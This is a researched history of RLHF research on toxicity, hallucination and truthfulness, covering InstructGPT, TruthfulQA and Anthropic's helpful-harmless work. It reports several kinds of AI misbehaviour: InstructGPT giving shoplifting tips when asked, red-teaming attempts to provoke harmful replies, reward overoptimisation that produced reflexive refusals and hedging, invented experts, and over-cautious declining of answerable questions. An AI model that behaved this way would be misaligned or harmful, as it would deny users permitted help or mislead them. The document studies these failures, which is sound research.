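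Solaiman and Dennison described their positions as reflecting a single, American cultural lens. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of conflicting values in GPT-3, welcomed the human involvement but said the process took a lot of labour, time and money. It also pointed out that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all matter.

### What the classifiers got wrong

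Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the text, and the raters agreed that the remedies had reduced toxicity. But after the strongest remedies, most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored as very likely toxic were harmless. Of the texts the API flagged from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

This is partly because false alarms make up more of a classifier's flags as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 18 harmless ones, so most of its flags are right. If a remedy leaves only 5 toxic texts in 1,000, it flags 4 or 5 of them and about 20 harmless ones. Lowering the score further then mostly means removing harmless text.

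The filters also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text about some groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but data filtering worsened predictions more for the sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other remedies. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, but 4.3-fold on those that mentioned minority identities. They also tested GeDi, which steers a model by combining its probabilities with those of a smaller model. Without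 steering, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on their White-Aligned equivalents. GeDi's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. That setting is extreme, and some of the damage arose because the methods were trained on online comments rather than tweets, but the gap also widened at milder settings.

Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and abusive comments often name the groups they attack. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to associate the dialect and the group names with toxicity. A reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same fault, and reinforcement learning would then train the language model to use the dialect and the names less often.

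Perplexity can also fail to reflect the damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter passes every text with probability at least $\epsilon$, it raises the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln \epsilon$. A filter that rejected texts about women 99% of the time would add at most 0.046 to the loss per token on a 100-token text, even though users would almost never see a text about women.

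### A toxicity classifier as the reward

In this line of work, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) came closest to RLHF with *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) by proximal policy optimization with a KL penalty, much as OpenAI had done in 2019, but used the output of a toxicity classifier as the reward. To reduce the bias against minorities, they trained the classifier to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation as well as toxicity, so that it could learn to tell such mentions from toxic text.

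With 20 continuations per prompt, the share of toxic prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%, and the share for non-toxic prompts fell from 23% to 0.5%. Further training on non-toxic text lowered the share for toxic prompts only to 45%. Perplexity stayed about the same or improved on prompts about most groups, but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion. Without the KL penalty, the model wrote inoffensive nonsense, such as one word fragment repeated to the end of the line.

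Annotators shaped this reward by judging whether comments other people had posted online were toxic, not by comparing the model's outputs. A non-toxic continuation could therefore earn the maximum reward even if it was dull, false or irrelevant, and only the KL penalty protected its quality. A reward based on human preferences would have reflected many qualities besides toxicity, but Faal and colleagues left that to future work.

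The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly lower a toxicity score when the reward measures nothing else. It is weaker evidence that readers would notice less toxicity, because the researchers measured success with Perspective API, and Jigsaw both developed that tool and published the comments that trained the reward. If the two classifiers share errors, some of the drop in the score may not reflect less toxic text.

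### Summaries that add facts

Researchers had also been studying made-up text separately. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) reported 80% fewer "fake summaries" from a system that extracted facts from the source sentence and used them to guide the summary. *FEQA* (2020) found that factual errors became more common as summaries copied less from their source, the same trade-off that OpenAI's first summarisation models had shown.

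Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google made the most thorough count of hallucinations in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They gave annotators 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four systems. For each system, the annotators found information that the article did not support in 73% to 79% of the summaries. Some of these hallucinations were intrinsic, which means they misrepresented the article, such as by calling a likely candidate for mayor of London a former mayor. More were extrinsic, which means they added information that was not in the article.

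The journalists' own summaries were no better by this measure, since 77% contained unsupported content. These summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which often give facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Systems trained to imitate them also learned to add unsupported details. The journalists presumably knew their facts, but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

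Maynez and colleagues tried a remedy that needed no preference data. They used a classifier to estimate whether the article entailed each of the four systems' summaries, then kept the summary with the highest score. This raised the share of fully supported summaries to 32%, from 27% for the best single system. They warned that a system could easily get a high score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. Two earlier projects had used related scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, but neither had checked whether the summaries became more faithful.

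### TruthfulQA and popular falsehoods

A model answering without a source text can be wrong because it has learned its training data too well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such errors imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely in the training text because people often make them. The paper introduced 817 questions written to provoke these errors, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

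An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively. The table gives the results for GPT-3.

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% |
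| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| 175 billion, prompted to be truthful | 58% | 63% | 21% |

The finding that larger models were less truthful became well known, but the smallest model gave true answers more often largely because it said less. The last column shows that the largest model had a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative. The researchers had also discarded questions that the largest model consistently got right, which counted against it. Still, larger models were also less truthful in two other families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/J, which had not been used to choose the questions. And when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Both results fit the idea that the larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

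Asking the largest model to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only three points. Most of the gain came from answers that avoided the question, so the headline score can mislead anyone who uses it to judge RLHF.

Lin and colleagues thought that larger models alone were unlikely to solve the problem. They suggested remedies including fine-tuning on examples of truthfulness, as Solaiman and Dennison had done for values, and RLHF, which OpenAI had used for summaries. Reward models were thus one proposed solution to a problem that other work had defined.

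### Feedback works only if people notice falsehoods

Owain Evans, who had worked on TruthfulQA, soon considered these remedies at greater length in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). The paper proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, not just honesty. An honest system says only what it believes, which is hard to check, and training that rewards false statements could produce a system that believes them.

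They listed RLHF among the promising methods, alongside filtering the training text and retrieving facts from trusted sources. But reinforcement learning that rewards clicks can produce falsehoods optimised to attract clicks. To train a model to be truthful, people must judge whether its statements are true and mark down the false ones.

Suppose labelers compare a confident false answer with a cautious true one. They spot the falsehood with probability $d$ and then reject it. Otherwise they choose the confident answer 80% of the time. They therefore choose the false answer with probability $0.8(1-d)$, so the reward model scores it below the true one only if $d$ is greater than 0.375. If labelers catch half the falsehoods, they choose the false answer 40% of the time, and full optimisation with $\beta = 0.1$ cuts its odds against the true answer about 58-fold. If they catch only a fifth, they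 choose it 64% of the time, and the same training raises its odds about 315-fold.

Evans and colleagues expected the task to get harder as AI systems came to know more than the people judging them. They compared the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. One suggestion was to have other AI systems help the human judges.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

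At the end of 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, covered both problems by defining an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do what the user asks. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses suitable uncertainty and doesn't misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory text and refuses to help with dangerous acts. The researchers acknowledged that these aims can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help to harm somebody. They also thought that honesty might need less human input to train because it is the most objective of the three.

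Askell and colleagues used a prompt instead of a reward model in their tests of toxicity and truthfulness. The prompt consisted of 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, placed before the user's text. They also fine-tuned copies of the models to reproduce the prompt's effect without it, which they called context distillation. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the unmodified models became more toxic with size. Both methods reduced toxicity, and on toxic prompts the reduction was much larger in the biggest models. The researchers noted that methods designed specifically against toxicity could achieve much more. *UniDetox* (2025) later tested a safety prompt on smaller models and found that it had little effect on one model of about 7 billion parameters and failed to detoxify two others of similar size.

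Context distillation slightly improved the largest models' performance on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Prompting with examples from TruthfulQA itself helped far more, and the researchers concluded that the benchmark's questions were not a difficult alignment problem on their own.

They also encountered the difficulty that Evans and colleagues had described. Contractors chatted with pairs of prompted models and chose the more helpful and honest replies. Larger models won more often up to 13 billion parameters, but the contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from one four times its size. The researchers doubted that the two were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' limited instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

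Askell and colleagues trained reward models, which they called preference models, and compared them with models trained by imitation. The preference models were much better at picking the better answer on tasks with many degrees of quality, such as ranking summaries, but had little or no advantage on tasks with only two possible labels, such as whether code passes its tests. None of the nine tasks measured toxicity, and TruthfulQA was not among them.

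## 2022: InstructGPT and its results on truthfulness and toxicity

In its next large RLHF project, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) begin *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by noting that large language models can produce text that is "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful". None of OpenAI's earlier RLHF papers had made reducing toxic text a goal.

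OpenAI's main aim in using a reward model for InstructGPT was to make the model do what its user asks. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives the motive as making models more helpful and truthful, and less harmful and biased. GPT-3, a base model, often answered an instruction with more text of the same kind. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and GPT-3 replies with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

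Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to respect a user's implicit intentions as well as explicit instructions, and they counted truthfulness and the absence of toxic text among the implicit ones. They adopted Askell and colleagues' three criteria of helpful, honest and harmless, but measured truthfulness instead of honesty because they could not determine what a model believes.

### The recipe

The team trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they began with SFT, then trained a reward model, then used reinforcement learning, but the range of tasks was much wider than before. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where a notice told them that OpenAI might use their text for training. Among the reward model's prompts, 46% asked for open-ended writing, 12% asked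 a question without supplying a source, and 11% asked for ideas. Annotators marked only 19% as closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation, where a reader can check the answer against the prompt.

About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI did the labelling. To get the job, candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI favoured people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time and whose replies scored 6 out of 7. It wanted a team that could recognise offence against many kinds of people, so it also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to do this for.

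| Stage | Training prompts | What the labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13,000 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote almost 90% of the SFT prompts because the project needed instructions to start with and customers had rarely given GPT-3 any. Many of these tasks called for very short answers, and half of the example answers to labeler-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens. Their short length affects how we should read the results on hallucination and toxicity.

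A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking saves labeling time, but the comparisons overlap. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons from one prompt at once and averaging the usual pairwise loss over them. This was also faster, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

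The team trained all three sizes of InstructGPT against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have fit the labels better, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. To check whether the scores reflected only the preferences of particular labelers, the team trained reward models on some labelers' choices and tested them on the others'. These models predicted 72% of the choices made by the labelers they were trained on and 70% of those made by the rest. Labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

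In the last stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

The first average is the reward with its KL penalty, as in 2019. The second, which the researchers called the pretraining mix, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. They set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. Labelers rated answers highest when $\beta$ was between 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 (no penalty) or 2 (a very strong penalty).

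### Why the recipe spread

The results on customers' prompts gave OpenAI a commercial reason to use the method. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with the SFT model of the same size, so the reward stage improved considerably on imitation alone.

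Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT also took far less computing than training GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, or 0.1% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. In a talk that Scale (2022) wrote up, Long Ouyang said it could make more sense for a developer to spend money on human feedback than on computing.

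Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They worried that developers would not adopt a method that reduced performance too much. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining mix | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
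| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage recovered most of the losses. Making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger, which was tested on a smaller model, did not recover most of them. The full-sized InstructGPT still scored only 15.2 on DROP without worked examples, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The SFT model had already fallen to 15.8, so the reward stage was not the main cause of that loss.

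Other developers kept the overall method but changed the details. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 explainer by Lambert and three co-authors, includes the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty, but treats SFT as optional and the pretraining mix as an extra that OpenAI had tried. It notes that Anthropic and DeepMind used much larger reward models, closer in size to the models they were training. SFT has since become standard, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from Lambert's course, teaches it as the first step of the pipeline.

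### Helpfulness came first in training

When labelers produced the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they instead prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues described as "what we really care about".

Suppose one answer gives the user everything they asked for but invents a detail, while another is accurate but incomplete. A labeler following the training priorities could reasonably choose the first, and the reward model learned from choices made under those priorities. A labeler following the evaluation rules would usually choose the second, unless the first was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

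The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not decided which. Different products carry different risks, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. They therefore let InstructGPT comply with harmful instructions, and called this perhaps its greatest limitation. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed more questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

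InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and avoiding offense, so the results don't show how truthful or inoffensive RLHF could make a model if labelers put those qualities first.

### Less made-up content than GPT-3, but more than SFT

For closed-domain tasks from customers, labelers marked whether each answer made up information that wasn't in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. The announcement also gave figures for the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is a fairer baseline than GPT-3.

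| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The paper gives InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 21% and the announcement gives it as 17.2%, and neither explains the difference. The SFT model hallucinated about four-fifths less often than GPT-3. By either figure, InstructGPT, the RLHF model, hallucinated at least twice as often as the SFT model.

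Some readers have concluded that RLHF made hallucination worse. The figures, though limited, support that conclusion, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 7.8% and 17.2%. About 12% of the 3,196 test prompts, or roughly 380, were closed-domain. If labelers rated one answer from each model to all of these prompts, the gap is about four standard errors.

The reward model may not explain the whole gap, because RLHF did not start from the SFT model in the table. The researchers trained that model on the example answers for 16 passes and chose the version that the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT started from a model trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and reinforcement learning then added more pretraining text. InstructGPT may therefore have kept more of GPT-3's behavior than the SFT model did, including its tendency to make things up. A hallucination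 rate for the actual starting model would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't report one.

Length may account for much of the gap too. An answer counts as a hallucination if any part of it is made up, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. If every stretch of text carries the same independent risk, an answer $k$ times as long as SFT's would contain no hallucination with probability $(1 - 0.078)^k$. This equals InstructGPT's $1 - 0.172$ when

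$$k = \frac{\ln 0.828}{\ln 0.922} \approx 2.3.$$

If InstructGPT's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other model's, the two models made things up equally often per word. With the paper's figure of 21%, InstructGPT's answers would have to be 2.9 times as long for the rates to match.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report the lengths of these answers, but InstructGPT's were probably longer because the SFT model had learned from mostly short examples. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared two later OpenAI models and found that the RLHF model wrote about 65% more text than the supervised one when summarising the same 60 articles. If InstructGPT's answers were longer by roughly the same ratio, length alone would raise a rate of 7.8% to only 12.5%, explaining about half of the gap in the announcement.

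One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's example answer names nine ingredients and nothing else. InstructGPT's list adds details that aren't in the recipe, including an oven temperature and quantities such as eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. A shopper might still find the longer list more useful, and labelers who put helpfulness first might well reward it.

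Not all of InstructGPT's errors came from saying more. In a sample based on a news article about unemployment, it wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, although the article said they had slowed. The labeler who wrote the human example also made an error, giving the previous week's jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000.

The critics are therefore right in a narrow sense, because InstructGPT made things up more often on closed-domain tasks than the SFT model, which was trained only on examples. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the reward model, from longer answers or from the different starting point. Closed-domain tasks were also a small part of the test. Over all prompts, labelers who were supposed to put truthfulness first still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model.

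### TruthfulQA went the other way

SFT made almost no difference to the score on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, but RLHF roughly doubled it. This is the paper's best evidence that the reward stage made a model more truthful. As with the 2020 summaries, the extra human labels may explain part of the gain.

Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the answers because Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, had pointed out that automatic scoring exaggerated the gains from RLHF. Ouyang's team called the improvements on the human ratings "small but significant", except for the smallest InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

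The automatic scores are more detailed and still useful for seeing how the models changed their answers. The table gives them for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last two columns show results for prompts that included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, with instruction | True and informative, with instruction |
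|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 22.6% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| RLHF without pretraining mix | 75.5% | 75.2% | 87.9% | 38.2% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 81.5% | 49.4% |

Without the instruction, nearly all of the RLHF models' true answers were also informative, so they weren't raising their scores by avoiding the questions. SFT raised the share of true answers too, but mostly with uninformative ones. With the instruction, the RLHF models also became more evasive. The 6-billion-parameter version without the pretraining mix gave true answers 92.8% of the time, but only 18.7% of its answers were both true and informative.

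The pretraining mix made RLHF acceptable on other benchmarks, but it seems to have reduced truthfulness somewhat, one of RLHF's stated aims, at least in a small model. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the automatic score for true and informative answers was 52.4% without the mix and 28.5% with it. Both versions trained against the same reward model, so neither the labels nor the scoring can explain the difference. The mix may also explain the exception in the human ratings, since the smallest model fell behind GPT-3 only when trained with it.

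Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward appropriate expressions of uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed several factors and possibilities, including that the pumpkin might break.

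InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories from "some experts", including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It ended by saying that there was no hard evidence for these theories, but it had invented the experts. Neither of the paper's measures would count this as a failure, because the prompt supplies no source text and the question isn't in TruthfulQA. Questions without a source made up 12% of the reward model's prompts, but the paper doesn't report how often the models invented facts when answering them.

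### Less toxic only when asked

To measure toxicity, the team drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic. Each model continued every prompt under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average Perspective API scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

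| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive | Offensive minus respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| RLHF without pretraining mix | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 | 0.222 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 | 0.204 |

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and its average toxicity score was 16% lower. Without any instruction, the advantage disappeared. When instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

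The toxicity figures in OpenAI's announcement exactly match the column for the respectful instruction. OpenAI didn't mention that instruction there, so a reader would naturally assume the figures describe how the models normally behave.

Even with the instruction, little of the reduction in toxicity came from the reward model. SFT alone lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.199, and InstructGPT scored only 0.003 lower. Without the instruction, RLHF reversed all of SFT's improvement.

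RLHF did make the model follow instructions more closely, as the last column shows. Switching from the respectful to the offensive instruction raised the SFT model's toxicity score by 0.057 and InstructGPT's by 0.204, more than three times as much. The RLHF model without the pretraining mix responded just as strongly, so the mix doesn't explain the difference. Following instructions more closely lowers toxicity only if the user wants it lowered.

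Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 of the prompts and confirmed the main results. They found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful and about equally toxic when neither was. They rated the SFT model the least toxic, but also found its continuations the least plausible and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that it might be writing very short or degenerate text. This is plausible because its training examples were brief, and very short text has less room for toxic content. If so, SFT's low toxicity score partly reflects poor writing, and it would be unfair to conclude from it that RLHF made the model more toxic.

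Labelers may have seen too little toxic text to teach the reward model much about toxicity. A labeler's choice between two non-toxic answers carries no information about toxicity, and only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts had sensitive content. On customers' prompts, the models wrote sexual or violent text or insulted protected groups so rarely that the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

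RLHF didn't reduce bias either. The team used pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If a model gives one sentence of the pair a share $p$ of their combined probability, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An even split scores 1 and an 80:20 split scores 0.72, so a higher score means a weaker preference. On Winogender, a set of 120 such questions about gender and occupations, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT fell to 0.696, a drop that counts as more bias. But entropy doesn't measure which sentence the model prefers, so a model that always favoured the less stereotyped one would also score badly. Ouyang and colleagues concluded only that the instructed models were more certain, whether or not their choices followed stereotypes.

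### How the result became the standard account

OpenAI announced on 27 January 2022 that its InstructGPT models followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 and were "more truthful and less toxic", though the same announcement called the decreases in toxic output small. OpenAI also made the models the default on its API, the service through which developers use its models, and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

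The short summary of the results spread more widely than the qualifications. Analytics India Magazine repeated OpenAI's statements about TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts almost word for word. *A Kinder Gentler Language Model*, an early summary for people learning about AI, swapped the toxicity and TruthfulQA scores. Its readers would have thought that toxicity had improved a lot and truthfulness only a little, the reverse of what OpenAI had found.

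ChatGPT then brought the method to a much wider public. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the chatbot as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with RLHF using the same methods but slightly different data collection. ChatGPT could also decline inappropriate requests, which InstructGPT's labelers had not tried to teach. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and said this was hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". It added that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

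Explainers published after ChatGPT's launch described RLHF as the way to align a language model with human values. Hugging Face called ChatGPT RLHF's most recent success, but argued for the method on the general grounds that good text is hard to define and people can judge it. It warned that the resulting models could still write harmful or false text without signaling uncertainty. A later tutorial, freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, ranks the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT among the most important milestones in the history of AI and presents it as a move toward more useful and reliable models.

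### The InstructGPT that had no reward model

Many people were drawing conclusions about RLHF from a model that OpenAI had trained differently. Ouyang and colleagues called their RLHF-trained models InstructGPT, and OpenAI used the same name in its announcement for the models on its API. In a footnote, OpenAI added that it had trained the API models with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe later.

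In 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong reported that text-davinci-002, an API model, often gave nearly the same answer however many times a user asked. In the post's original title, the writer mistakenly attributed this to RLHF. In a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the writer reported having discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

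OpenAI eventually named the method, FeedME, in a published index of its models. FeedME fine-tunes a model on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7, the top score. It uses human judgements to select training data, but no reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF might still have had an indirect influence. According to a commenter on the correction, Jan Leike, one of the paper's two team leaders, said that the top-rated outputs came from a mixture of previously trained models, and some of those may have used RLHF.

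People later disagreed about whether OpenAI had misled them. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* called it a clear case of lying. Someone replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the paper's model, although it was easy to get that impression and the company did little to correct it. The poster then challenged others to name anyone who had understood the situation between January and October 2022. Whatever OpenAI intended, observations of text-davinci-002 from that period are evidence about fine-tuning on selected answers, not about reward models.

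OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did use a reward model and PPO, on 28 November 2022. In an email to customers that Scale quoted, OpenAI advertised better writing, an ability to follow more complex instructions, and better long-form text. Scale, which had supplied human feedback for the model, compared it with text-davinci-002 on classifying reviews, writing poems and summarising articles. The new model was much better at classifying reviews without worked examples, slightly worse with them, and wordier throughout. Neither the advertised improvements nor Scale's tests covered toxicity or factual accuracy.

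## 2021 to 2023: assistants rewarded for harmlessness and for supported answers

InstructGPT's labelers combined all their judgments of an answer into a single ranking, giving priority to helpfulness. Around the same time, other teams asked people narrower questions, such as which of two replies was more harmful or whether a quoted source supported a claim. These answers give a reward model far more information about toxicity and hallucination than an overall preference does.

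### Separate comparisons for harm

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons for Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Researchers call this provocation red-teaming.

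| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling with an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. A reward model trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set, presumably because the most helpful reply to someone planning a robbery is also a harmful one. Reward models trained on both sets learned to judge both qualities, and large models did so more easily. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for the largest.

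Crowdworkers found assistants trained only for helpfulness far easier to lead into harmful answers than assistants trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both kinds went through reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but they were rewarded for different things. In this comparison, RLHF made assistants less harmful only when people had labelled harm. InstructGPT was likewise more toxic than GPT-3 when users asked for offensive text.

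The harmlessness data covered both offensive language and dangerous assistance, so a model trained on it could become less harmful without becoming less toxic. The team's main evaluations didn't include a toxicity benchmark such as RealToxicityPrompts. The nearest substitute was a sentiment classifier, which rated the RLHF models' sentences as more positive than the base models' for every racial and religious group the team tested. But the classifier gave a score near zero to a respectful description of an atheist, and the RLHF models' gender biases closely followed those of the base models.

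The harmlessness reward was also easy to overoptimise. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well as a response to a harmful request and is easy to learn. Their crowdworkers had chosen the worse reply at each turn of the conversation, so the model learned what to avoid but very little about how to respond well. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

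RLHF improved the larger models' scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It closed a little less than half of the gap between a base model's score with no examples in the prompt and its score with 50. The gain may have come from the researchers telling crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", though the researchers didn't expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

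The reward model inherited this weakness. On a separate set of test comparisons, it made three confident mistakes, all failures of honesty. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored a polished explanation with false details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538), much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written both replies, and the model had been trained only on machine-written ones, so the example may exaggerate its usual error rate. Still, Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty.

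### Replacing human harmlessness labels

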